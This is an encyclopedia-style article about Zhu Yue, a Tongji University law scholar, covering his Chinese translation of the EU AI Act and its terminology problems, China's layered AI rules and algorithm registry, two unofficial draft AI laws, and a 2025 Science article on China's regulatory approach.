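# Zhu Yue, Tongji University scholar of AI regulation

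## Zhu Yue's career and the laws he writes about

Zhu Yue (朱悦) is an assistant professor at Tongji University Law School in Shanghai who writes about the regulation of artificial intelligence. He explains European law to Chinese readers and Chinese law to foreign ones. He publishes in English as Yue Zhu.

Both audiences have practical reasons to read him. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to risk and applies to foreign companies that sell into the European market. A Chinese exporter has to find out whether the Act covers its product, and then whether each duty falls on the company that built the system, the importer, the distributor, or the customer that uses it. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act: Research Report on Compliance and Risk Prevention* (East China University of Political Science and Law, 2026) puts these questions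 first in its advice to Chinese firms going abroad. The Act has no official Chinese version, so anyone working in Chinese depends on a translator and on people who can explain the translation.

China has no single AI law. The rules are spread across statutes, cabinet regulations, agency rules and technical standards, so foreign readers can easily mistake a policy slogan for a legal duty or miss a duty set out in a standard.

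### Posts and publications

Zhu is an assistant professor at Tongji University Law School and a research fellow at the Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance, according to the author note in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, a survey he co-wrote with Wang and others. His author profile at the academic journal *Internet Policy Review* confirms the Tongji post and gives his field as "cyber and information law". No reliable source gives his degrees, his earlier posts or the date he joined Tongji.

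More is on record about Zhang Taolue, one of Zhu's co-authors and a professor at the same law school, who directs its research centre on internet and AI law. The publication list in Tongji University's *Prof. ZHANG Taolue* (2020, updated May 2026) starts with patent history and open-source software in the early 2000s. By 2026 it includes an article comparing how European and Chinese AI legislation might exempt open-source AI from regulation, so Zhang shares Zhu's interest in how regulation treats openly published models. Zhang also holds a post at a "Shanghai AI Governance Collaborative Innovation Center", very likely the same body as Zhu's under another English name.

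Many researchers share the name Yue Zhu, and a search under it brings up plenty of work by other people. Three works have a firm link to the Tongji scholar:

- A Chinese translation of the final text of the EU AI Act (2024 or later), which Helen's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an online list of resources, credits to "Zhu Yue of Tongji University".
- *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China: Retrospect and Prospect* (about November 2024), a survey whose five authors share credit equally, with Zhu as corresponding author.
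- *China's Emerging Regulation Towards an Open Future for AI* (9 October 2025), an article in *Science* with ten authors, Zhu first among them.

Zhu was also co-corresponding author of the last of these, according to *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. He also publishes comparative commentary on the Chinese app WeChat. It is unclear whether he wrote earlier articles on data protection or algorithms, and the Internet Policy Review profile lists no articles.

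### The four tiers of Chinese law

All three works assume some knowledge of how Chinese law is structured. Wang and colleagues sort it into four tiers, in descending order of authority. The first is laws, which come from the National People's Congress, the legislature. The second is administrative regulations, which come from the State Council, the central government's cabinet. The third includes both local regulations and the departmental rules that ministries and agencies issue. The fourth is normative documents, which are the notices, opinions and guidelines officials use to fill in what the higher tiers leave vague. Wang and colleagues define AI much as the EU AI Act does, as an automated system with some degree of autonomy that can influence physical or virtual surroundings through predictions, recommendations or decisions. Chinese and EU law therefore deal with roughly the same objects,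 which makes them easier to compare.

China has no dedicated AI law at the top tier, but general statutes still apply. The criminal law covers fraud committed with AI, and the legislature's legal affairs office has said that those who supply the technology for face-swapping fraud are liable too. Legislators have also been adding AI provisions to statutes on other subjects. Wang and colleagues point to proposals on finance, road traffic, the environment and academic degrees. The proposal on degrees raised the question of whether a student who lets AI write a dissertation has breached academic integrity. They compare the spread of subjects to Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists the sensitive uses that the Act treats as high-risk. The comparison works for the range of topics but is little guide to the weight of the duties, since a single clause in a law on degrees requires far less than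 a compliance regime.

Since they wrote, a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law has added an Article 20 on AI, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes as requiring the state to support innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. The article sets out no detailed duties for companies. Its main use is that agencies that want to write AI rules can now cite a statute that mentions AI. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but it has published no official draft of an AI law.

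The second tier has no AI-specific regulation either, though two State Council regulations overlap with the subject and matter to companies that run chatbots or video feeds. The one on network data security, in force since 1 January 2025, covers personal data, cybersecurity, content safety and algorithmic discrimination by large platforms. The other, in force since 1 January 2024, protects minors online, and its Article 19 addresses addiction to algorithm-driven services on phones and similar devices.

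Most of the rules that name AI directly are on the third tier. Several provinces and cities have written their own, including Shanghai, whose regulation promoting its AI industry took effect in October 2022. Wang and colleagues see little legal value in these local rules, which mostly repeat national requirements and exist to encourage regional industry. The departmental rules matter far more. Normative documents, on the fourth tier, cover narrower subjects such as biometric identification, social credit, financial regulation and autonomous driving.

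Technical standards fall outside the four tiers but provide much of the practical detail on how to meet a legal duty. For example, if a rule requires a provider to keep its service safe, a standard can specify what to test and how. China has both mandatory and recommended standards. Ignoring a recommended standard does not in itself break the law, but a company that follows one may be presumed to have complied with the underlying rule, or at least have favourable evidence in court. When Wang and colleagues wrote, China had one proposed mandatory standard for AI and many recommended ones.

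They liken this to the EU's harmonised standards. The two are similar, but the European version is firmer because the EU AI Act itself grants the presumption of conformity to a company that follows a harmonised standard. For China, the survey describes the benefit only as something that following a standard *can* bring. Chinese standards also have an explicit industrial purpose. The 2024 national guidelines for AI standardisation prioritised innovation and the needs of enterprises, along with cooperation across the industry.

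### The Cyberspace Administration's three sets of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, dominates the third tier. It has issued three sets of rules, one each for recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2023) called them China's "most concrete and impactful" regulations on algorithms and AI when the generative AI rules were still a draft.

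China first regulated recommendation algorithms, which choose the next video, news item or product that a user sees. The CAC and three other departments issued the rules at the end of 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, has translated a Chinese commentary on them that opens with the popular notion that phone apps can "read your mind". To address that worry, the rules require providers, among other duties, to give users a convenient way to turn recommendations off. The commentary presents the rules as a global precedent for regulating a specific type of algorithm.

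The second set followed in late 2022 and covers deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for images, sound, video and text that algorithms generate or alter. Providers must label such content, including deepfakes, where it could mislead the public. ChatGPT appeared at about the same time, and within months the CAC was drafting rules for chatbots and image generators too.

That third set was the hardest to pass. The first draft, from April 2023, required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. As The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) explains, early Chinese models relied on openly available foreign ones such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sources like Reddit and Wikipedia. Those sources contain material that China censors. It is hard to see how a company building on such a model could have given that guarantee. The final version, the Interim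 Measures of July 2023, instead requires providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of training data. It applies to generative AI services offered to the public in China, so it doesn't cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public.

Who brought about the change is harder to say. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the reporters that some influential technology companies had lobbied successfully for changes to policies at the draft stage. She was speaking of Chinese tech policy in general, and her remark does not show that lobbying rewrote this particular clause. The economic climate offers another explanation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras:

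| Era | Period | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Go | 2017 to early 2020 | Little regulation, heavy investment |
| Crackdown | 2020 to late 2022 | The Communist Party reasserts control over technology companies |
| Catch-Up | 2022 to early 2025 | Looser restrictions, to help growth |
| Crossroads | From early 2025 | Growing technological confidence in a weaker economy |

The recommendation rules date from the crackdown, and the deep synthesis rules from its last weeks. The Interim Measures came after the government had turned back towards growth. On this account, officials had their own reasons to soften the draft, though companies may also have persuaded them to.

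Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar and another of Zhu's co-authors on the *Science* article, argues in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that China's approach stands out for "rapid, targeted regulatory responses to concrete problems", with regulators stepping in once an application has begun to cause public concern. The Interim Measures, for example, came about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and a full statute would have taken far longer. The drawback is that each new kind of product can require a new set of rules.

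The CAC opened a consultation on labels for AI-generated content in September 2024. In 2026 regulators finished a regulation on AI "companions", chatbots that offer emotional company. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, the final version softened several requirements, much as the Interim Measures had, but tightened the protection of children. Children under 14 need a parent's consent, and companies may not offer virtual partners to minors. The newsletter also describes a major standards body's 90-page report on the safety of AI agents, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards.

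### The algorithm registry

The CAC's three sets of rules share one procedure, the algorithm registry. Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file detailed information about their algorithms with the CAC. This category is broad enough to include most large consumer products. Wang and colleagues regard the registry as the centre of the agency's whole approach. Their view makes sense because the CAC learns from the filings who is running which algorithms, and it can extend the procedure to a new technology without designing another. Much of the filed information is public, so outside researchers can use it too.

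By August 2024 the registry held 2,579 entries: 1,919 deep synthesis algorithms (about three quarters of the total), 446 information service algorithms, 188 generative AI services and 26 local entries. Wang and colleagues, who cite this tally, describe all the entries as deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI, which is slightly inaccurate. The total measures how many services had filed, not how closely officials had examined each one.

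### The risk tiers of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act starts from the harm that a use of AI might do, whereas the CAC's rules start from a type of technology. The Act became law on 1 August 2024 (Lin, 2025, *The EU AI Act: Institutional Design, Normative Content and Governance Limits*) and sorts AI systems into four tiers. The top tier is a list of prohibited practices, which may include social scoring of employees and software that analyses their emotions (Däubler, 2024, *Background, Main Content and Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). High-risk systems, which can include tools for screening job applicants, are lawful, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of data and keep extensive records. The third tier carries transparency duties, so that people know, for instance, that they are talking to a machine. All other systems count as minimal risk and carry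 few duties. General-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, have separate rules, listed in Article 1 alongside the prohibitions and the high-risk requirements (European Parliament and the Council, 2024). Däubler worries that the regime may overburden small firms and that its vaguer provisions will be hard to apply. An amendment of June 2026 postponed the dates on which the duties for two classes of high-risk system begin to apply.

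## The Chinese translation of the EU AI Act and the WeChat commentary

Zhu translated the EU AI Act into Chinese before it became law. His version runs to 126 pages and opens with a short preface, in which he wrote that the European Commission, the Parliament and the Council (which represents the national governments) had finished the final text together on 19 January 2024. The member states' representatives didn't approve the compromise until 2 February, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Until then, some observers feared that Germany, France and Italy could still block it. Zhu listed the Council's committee stage among the remaining steps, so he very likely wrote the preface before the 2 February vote.

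Zhu said he published the translation at once because he thought the law unusually important for AI and the digital economy worldwide and wanted Chinese readers to have a preliminary reference. He promised to revise the translation as feedback arrived and to follow it soon with an article-by-article study drawing on the law's whole legislative history.

### The January version and its revisions

Zhu warned readers about the numbering. EU officials had settled the substance but were still tidying the text, so some numbers started from −1, some mixed letters with figures, and others were repeated or skipped. Article 2 in his version has two paragraphs numbered 5a and two numbered 5b, but no 5d. The number 44c appears twice, for "non-personal data" and for the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Some cross-references point to annexes called XX, XY and YY.

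As Zhu noted, none of this changes what the law requires. However, the January version is risky to cite because some of its article numbers differ from those in the adopted Act. The duty to ensure staff are AI literate moved from Article 4b to Article 4, and the fundamental rights impact assessment moved from Article 29a to Article 27.

Zhu revised the translation, as he had promised. Helen's reading list has two later versions, one of the text that Parliament passed (14 March 2024) and one labelled as the finally adopted text (15 May 2024). The March version added bookmarks for the articles, which the list's compilers marked with a star. The May version is dated six days before the Council's vote, so Zhu presumably worked from the text ministers were about to approve. It is unclear whether the article-by-article study ever came out, and no publication of that kind is on record under his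 name.

The January version also has slips that seem to result from haste. In a recital (one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain the law's reasons) on police cooperation with foreign countries, Zhu's translation refers to an "Anti-Terrorism Law" where the adopted English text refers to supervision under the Act itself. In several places, the translation uses 培训, the word for training staff, for training AI models. These slips are easy to spot, but the definitions need closer reading because they determine who owes which duty.

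### Four translation choices

**Provider (提供者).** The Act places its heaviest duties on the provider, defined in English as whoever develops an AI system "or has an AI system developed" and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The quoted phrase covers a company that pays a contractor to build a system and sells it under its own brand. Zhu wrote 已开发, "has already developed", so he seems to have read the English as a past tense. Under his wording, the company that commissioned the work might conclude that it is not a provider. A careful reader could catch the mistake from recital 53, which Zhu correctly translates as making the provider responsible whether or not it designed or built the system.

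The noun 提供者 ("provider") is uncontroversial. East China University of Political Science and Law uses it, and so does the law firm Bird & Bird (2025) in its Chinese guide to the Act. But Chinese readers already know the word from the Interim Measures, where it means anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public. A bank that buys a chatbot and offers it to customers under the vendor's name could therefore be a provider under the Chinese rules but only a deployer under the European ones.

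A **deployer (部署者)** uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's original proposal called this party the "user", which could be taken to mean the consumer. 部署者 avoids that confusion, and the other Chinese versions use it too. Zhu's Article 13 still has the older word. It requires instructions that are clear to 用户 (users), where the adopted English text has "deployers". He may have been following the draft he was translating.

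He had more trouble with the phrase "under its authority". He translated it as 在其授权下, "under its authorisation", and in recital 6a he dropped "its". The recital can therefore be read as describing anyone who has permission to use a system. That would include a nurse whom a hospital allows to use a diagnostic tool, whereas the English refers to the hospital. The difference matters because deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties. According to Verfassungsblog, public bodies, private firms providing public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or insurance risk must assess the effects on fundamental rights.

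Zhu translated "general-purpose AI" in two ways. In the preface he wrote 通用目的人工智能, which includes the word for "purpose". In the Act's definitions he shortened it to 通用人工智能模型, as did Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University who translated the regulation as signed in June 2024. The short form is now common, but it is ambiguous because 通用人工智能 is also the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost everything.

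The Act's threshold is far lower. Under Recital 60b in Zhu's translation, a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on a large amount of data by large-scale self-supervision. A Chinese company with a modest language model would therefore have to write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. But the company might take 通用人工智能 to mean something much grander and assume that the rules don't apply to it. The longer form would have made this mistake less likely.

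The same recitals were particularly relevant to Chinese laboratories that publish their models openly. The recitals excuse freely licensed models from some of the transparency duties if the developer publishes the weights (the model's learned parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, and models that pose a systemic risk are not exempt. Developers generally lose the exemption if they charge for the model or for technical support. Verfassungsblog criticised the exemption because large companies can call a model open source when hardly anyone else has the computing power to use or reproduce it.

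**Operator (经营者, 运营商 or 运营者).** In the Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. Zhu used 经营者 for the definition in Article 3, 运营商 in Article 1, and both in recital 2. A lawyer would suspect that the two words have different meanings. 运营商 usually suggests a telecoms company, while 经营者 is the term for a business in Chinese consumer and competition law. Neither word suggests a public authority, although the Act's operators include public authorities that use AI. Ding chose 运营者 in Article 1, which resembles the term for "network operator" in China's Cybersecurity Law and fits a public body more easily.

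Zhu's translation similarly uses one term for two bodies involved in checking high-risk systems. A notifying authority is a government office that approves and monitors testing organisations, and a notified body is one of those organisations, often a private one. Zhu's Article 11 calls the notified body 通知机关, which his Article 3 defines as the notifying authority. His list of definitions omits number 22, the notified body. A small manufacturer reading his Article 11 could think that a government office must accept its simplified paperwork, when that duty falls on the notified body. Delilegal's *欧盟《人工智能法案》(中、英对照)第1-33条* (2024), a bilingual edition of the first 33 articles, uses separate terms, 通报机构 for the notifying authority and 评定机构 for the notified body.

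Zhu called the text 法, a law, from the start, whereas Delilegal and Bird & Bird were still calling it 法案, which ordinarily means a bill, after the Act had come into force.

These faults are in the January version, which Zhu offered as a first reference and soon replaced. It is unclear whether the May version corrected them, so anyone relying on his definitions should check them against the English.

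### The forecasts in the preface

Zhu also listed five steps remaining between the January text and a law in force, with dates for the two votes and a rough guide to the rest.

| Step | Zhu's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament votes | By 10 April 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| Council votes | In March or earlier | 21 May 2024 |
| Both presidents sign | Usually a few months, together with publication | 13 June 2024 |
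| Official Journal publishes the text | As above | 12 July 2024 |
| Act enters into force | 20 days after publication | 1 August 2024 |

Parliament passed the Act four weeks before the date he had given. The vote was 523 to 46, Meyer (2024) reported in *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*. His date was reasonable at the time, since Verfassungsblog also expected the vote in early April.

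His forecast for the Council was less accurate, as the Council took almost two months longer than he expected. He also placed its vote before Parliament's, which was unlikely because in the EU's ordinary procedure Parliament adopts its position first and the Council then approves it. A Council vote in March would normally have required Parliament to finish even sooner. National representatives approved the Act on 2 February, within his window, but his forecast also covered the full Council's vote.

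He was more realistic about the later steps than some of the press. That February, Caixin reported in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act to Take Effect in the First Half* (2024) that the Act would take effect by the end of June. Zhu allowed a few months after the votes for signature and publication, which pointed to the summer at the earliest. The Act was published in July and took effect in August, according to Willkie's *AI regulation in Europe* (2024).

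His forecast about the content was more useful to a company deciding whether to start work. He saw almost no chance of further substantive changes, and only a very slight chance of renewed trouble over parts of the rules on facial recognition in public places and on general-purpose AI. The exception for general-purpose AI made sense, because the German, French and Italian governments had fought to keep such models out of the Act.

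Zhu's forecast was correct, even in the two areas he had singled out. The final changes corrected footnotes and a few typing errors and put chapter headings in lower case, according to datenrecht.ch (2024). Article 1 has the same seven items in Zhu's January version as in Ding's translation of the signed text. The timetable did not change either. In Zhu's version, recital 88 says the duties for general-purpose models apply twelve months after entry into force, and they began to apply in August 2025. He deserves only modest credit for the forecast, since by early February Verfassungsblog was also predicting only editorial changes.

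He did not predict what would happen after the Act came into force. Under the original schedule, most of it would apply from 2 August 2026 and some provisions a year later. The June 2026 amendment delayed some high-risk duties as part of a wider "digital omnibus" revising the EU's digital rules. Readers using Zhu's 2024 versions need a newer source for the current dates. East China University of Political Science and Law warns Chinese firms that the delay is no reason to stop preparing, because the technical standards are running late while enforcement is getting stricter.

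### The WeChat commentary

Zhu's WeChat commentary is much harder to trace than the translation because ordinary search engines index little of what appears on the app. No public account can be confidently tied to him, nor can any dated article comparing Chinese, European and American rules. It is therefore unknown when or why he began commenting there, or what replies he received. His views on US AI law are also undocumented.

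The preface suggests how translation could have led Zhu to write commentary. In it, he was already explaining procedure and judging political risk for readers, and he saw the translation as groundwork for a longer study.

Some evidence suggests that people used the translation. A Chinese legal website hosts a copy of the January version, and Helen lists his versions ahead of those by Ding, Hong Yanqing (in four instalments) and the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The other Chinese texts share much of his vocabulary, but their translators could have chosen it independently. No reader counts have turned up for the translation or for anything he wrote on WeChat, so there is no evidence that the commentary was widely read.

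## The survey of China's AI rules and draft laws

Zhu wrote the survey *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* with Wang and three other co-authors in late 2024. It describes how China regulates AI without an AI law and discusses what kind of law the country should eventually pass. The views in it are the group's rather than Zhu's in particular.

Wang and colleagues find that in self-driving cars and finance, the two sectors they study most closely, regulators began with trials or narrow rules and extended them later. This let officials learn about a technology before committing the whole country to a set of rules. Wang and colleagues want general AI legislation to come in phases for the same reason. Courts and agencies would first stretch existing law to cover AI. Local governments would get delegated powers to test new rules, and the legislature would pass small laws on urgent problems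 while a comprehensive one slowly took shape. They credit this programme to a July 2024 news report on expert opinion and contribute the evidence from the two sectors themselves.

### Self-driving cars

Until 2018 the government mainly promoted the technology. The State Council's 2017 AI plan made self-driving cars a priority industry, but China had no rules for testing them on public roads. Beijing issued the first such rules in December 2017. Shanghai followed in February 2018 with more detailed rules on how to apply for a test, when officials could suspend one, and who was liable for an accident. In April 2018 three national ministries issued testing rules for the whole country.

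Wang and colleagues present this as local experience feeding into national policy. That is doubtful for this step, because the national rules came only four months after Beijing's and two after Shanghai's. The ministries may have borrowed the cities' wording, but few road tests could have taught them much by then.

The later steps fit the theory better. In 2021 China adopted a national standard defining the levels of automation, and the ministries extended their testing rules to demonstration services carrying passengers and freight. Shenzhen passed the country's first local law on these vehicles in June 2022, which gave driverless cars a clear legal basis on its roads. In November 2023 four ministries opened a national pilot for cars at levels 3 and 4. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 car doesn't need one within its permitted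 area. At about the same time, the transport ministry allowed remote safety officers to supervise fully autonomous vehicles in designated zones, with no one at the wheel.

Rules from 2021 cover the personal data that self-driving cars collect. In 2022 the natural resources ministry decided that recording a car's surroundings counts as surveying and mapping, which brought the detailed maps these cars rely on under separate rules.

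By August 2024 the authorities had issued 16,000 test permits and opened 32,000 kilometres of road for testing. In Wuhan alone, more than 400 vehicles had completed 1.58 million trips. Wang and colleagues treat these numbers as a sign of success. The rules clearly left the industry room to grow, but the survey gives no accident figures, so readers can't tell from it how well the rules protected the public.

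The last step, from ministry rules to a statute, has been very slow. A draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law dealt with self-driving cars in 2021. Draft revisions with a chapter on autonomous vehicles did not reach the legislature's standing committee until August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). They were not among the laws the committee adopted in November, almost nine years after Beijing's first testing rules.

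### Finance

Finance is a less flattering example. Robo-advisers, programs that recommend or manage investments, appeared in China in 2014 and spread quickly under loose rules. After frequent failures from 2016 on, regulators tightened requirements. They have since shut down nearly all services run by third-party firms and strictly limited those run by banks.

Regulators were more cautious with other uses. In 2024 the securities regulator issued rules requiring reporting and closer monitoring of programme trading, in which computers place the orders. For lending, the central bank published guidance in 2023 on what financial firms should disclose about their algorithms.

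Wang and colleagues see a shift from permissive to balanced regulation. That is fair for trading and credit, but the robo-adviser episode looks more like a boom followed by a ban. Permits probably explain why self-driving cars went differently. A city decides how many test cars go on its roads and where, whereas robo-advisers reached ordinary customers before anyone had tried them on a small scale. Chatbots can also skip small trials, because a company can offer one to millions of people on its first day, so the lesson from cars may not apply to them.

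### Chinese and European standards

Technical standards help turn sector rules into national practice, and they can be quicker to write than statutes. In October 2024 Wang and colleagues searched China's national standards platform and found 35 published AI standards (11 national, 11 industry and 13 local), with another 36 in development. International standards usually take two to three years to approve, so very few covered generative AI by then. China was already working on its own standards for training data, labelling and security.

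The survey compares China's 2024 standardisation guidelines with a 2023 EU report on AI standards and finds far more similarities than differences. Both sides tie their standards to existing law, combine domestic standards with international ones, and set strict requirements for training data. Both also follow the survey's "Discover-Resolve-Verify" pattern, in which they agree on terms, write standards for particular technologies and uses, and then check the risks and costs in practice. This last similarity is weak evidence that the two approaches are alike, because almost any standards programme would fit the description.

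The survey attributes the main difference to industry. China's digital economy was worth 53.9 trillion yuan in 2023, or 42.8% of GDP, and the EU has no platforms to match WeChat or Alipay. Chinese standards therefore cover chips, sensors and smart products as well as safety. The aim is to get AI into factories on a large scale. The explanation is plausible, but the survey never compares a Chinese standard with its European counterpart clause by clause, so an exporter couldn't tell from it whether a product that meets one would also meet the other.

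### The two unofficial drafts

Chinese academics had meanwhile drafted complete AI laws. A research group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the Model AI Law in August 2023, and DigiChina published it in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Version 2.0 followed in April 2024 with more on open source and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The rival Scholars' Draft came out in March 2024. Neither the Model AI Law nor the Scholars' Draft has official status.

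Under the Model AI Law, a company would need a permit for anything on a "negative list" of high-risk activities and would only have to register everything else. A new national AI authority would run the system so companies wouldn't face conflicting demands from several agencies. Version 2.0 added an expert ethics committee, duties for state bodies and large platforms, and incentives such as tax benefits for investment in AI safety.

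The Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), leaves supervision to existing government departments and puts a coordinating body above them, rather than creating a new regulator. It has no general permit list. The heaviest duties apply to "critical AI", which covers AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which other products are built) above a size the draft doesn't specify. Other laws can add to these categories.

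Officials decide which systems are critical. A provider has seven working days to register after receiving the notice. Developers and providers must also set up a security office, publish contact details for the person responsible, assess the risks at least once a year and keep an emergency plan.

| | Model AI Law | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new national AI authority | Existing departments under a coordinating body |
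| Before launch | A permit for listed activities, registration for the rest | A risk assessment by the company or a contractor, and a permit only where another rule requires one |
| High-risk systems | Strict oversight of listed activities | Extra duties once officials designate a system as critical |
| Liability | Depends on the company's role, with relief for those who took steps to comply | Providers pay if they broke their duties; for critical AI, they must prove they were not at fault |

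The algorithm registry, which had 2,579 entries in August 2024, gives a rough idea of how much work a permit system could create. If the permit list had covered only a tenth of those entries, officials would have had to decide about 260 applications.

Wang and colleagues endorse neither draft outright, though they prefer the Scholars' Draft. They like that a company can start work without prior approval, because this keeps costs down when a new product is most fragile. They also see the point of a single authority, and they worry that rules made sector by sector won't fit together. Article 66 of the Scholars' Draft, which sets up supervised pilots and offers participants some relief from liability, is probably the part of either draft closest to their own programme.

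Their summary understates how much the Scholars' Draft requires. They write that compliance duties begin only after officials designate a system as critical, but Article 42 requires a risk assessment before any AI product or service is offered, and Article 48 requires providers to put hidden labels in their content. They also say that developers of critical AI are liable unless they can prove otherwise, but Article 85 puts that burden on providers.

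Zhu has links to the groups behind both drafts. Zhang Linghan, the first-listed drafter of the Scholars' Draft, is one of his co-authors on the *Science* article. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists 30 creators, including the names of all five of the survey's authors. Many people are called Yue Zhu, so one match would mean little, but five are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The survey's authors probably helped write a later version of one of the drafts they had compared. It is unclear whether they were already involved when they wrote the survey.

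### The case for a comprehensive law now

Agency rules such as CAC measures rank below statutes, so they can't create an exception to copyright law or change who has to prove what in a civil suit. The Scholars' Draft would do both. Its Article 24 would let developers train models on copyrighted work without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose and doesn't unreasonably harm the owner, and if the developers clearly mark the source. Article 35 would let people whose interests an AI product significantly affects demand an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human involvement. Fines for serious violations could reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

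In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?, 2024), Zhang Linghan argues for a comprehensive law of general provisions that aims to promote development, with the details added in stages. Wang and colleagues also want gradual change, and differ from her mainly in wanting the general framework to come last.

Her position was the more popular one, at least among those who write draft laws. Drafters from both camps contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (The AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility, 2024), a symposium whose editors described support for faster AI legislation as the mainstream view among scholars.

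Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would hold off on a comprehensive law until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules are working. He told Legal Daily in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) that a law that tries to cover every industry tends to end up as vague principles. But AI keeps changing, so somebody can always say that lawmakers don't understand it well enough yet. Wang and colleagues have the same problem, as they never say what would show that it was time for a comprehensive law. Even Zhi thinks the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment should eventually move into higher-level law, to give them more force.

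### Legislation up to late 2026

China has so far taken the phased approach. Caixin reported that it had no national AI law as of 4 November 2026, and the government has not published an official draft.

The AI law has slipped slightly in the official legislative plans. According to Wang and colleagues, the State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills for the legislature. The 2026 plan, which China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates in full, lists 14 bills for submission and many more in preparation, but no AI law. It does list a financial law and the road traffic revisions, so the survey's two example sectors are ahead of AI as a whole. AI legislation appears only in the preface, where the State Council promises to speed it up. Legal Daily reported that the standing committee's own 2026 plan keeps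 AI among its preparatory projects, where it was in 2024.

Officials have sounded more eager over the year. In March the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). By July the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, was promising to speed up the AI Law itself, and in November one of its officials spoke of "basic" and comprehensive legislation. Three days later, the standing committee closed a session in which it ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization but passed no AI law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

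Given these promises, the government evidently still wants a standalone AI law. This counts against Werner's view, in *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* (2025), that the 2025 Cybersecurity Law amendments were a shift away from one.

The CAC has meanwhile kept regulating. Its rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. By then, the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

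The most striking activity is local, and the new drafts are more ambitious than the local AI regulations of 2024. Wang and colleagues had dismissed those regulations as mostly repeating national rules, although they hoped local governments would lead the experiments. Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen put AI regulations through a first reading in 2026, while Guangzhou was preparing for a third, according to Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026). Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health care, finance and justice when the people affected ask. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of technology whose risks are still uncertain. Hangzhou also wants to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for layoffs.

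All this fits what Wang and colleagues recommended, but they deserve only modest credit for foresight because they set no dates and China was already regulating this way when they wrote. It is also hard to tell a deliberately phased approach from ordinary delay.

Local governments can't settle every legal question about AI, either. The experts and local officials who spoke to Liaowang wanted national law to decide who is liable when AI causes harm and who holds the rights in training data. Academics are still proposing drafts of such a law, including one from Zhejiang University in October 2026.

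## The 2025 Science article on China's AI regulation

In October 2025, Zhu and nine co-authors defended China's approach to AI regulation in *China’s emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*, a short Policy Forum article in *Science*. According to its standfirst, proposals for new legislation seek "certainty, clarification, harmonization, and simplification", which implies that the existing rules fall short on all four. But Xinhua reported that Zhu and his co-authors also concluded that China's "six-pillar system" had been notably effective in encouraging open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control.

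The authors came from both camps in the debate over an AI law. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, Zhou Hui led the drafting of the Model AI Law and Zhang Linghan led that of the Scholars' Draft, while two other authors, Fu Hongyu and Wu Shaoqing, work at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Both companies publish powerful models for anyone to download, so they gain from light rules on open models. The drafters have been promoting a law of the kind the article recommends. These interests don't make the article wrong, and people inside the companies know what compliance involves, but readers have reason to want outside evidence that the system works.

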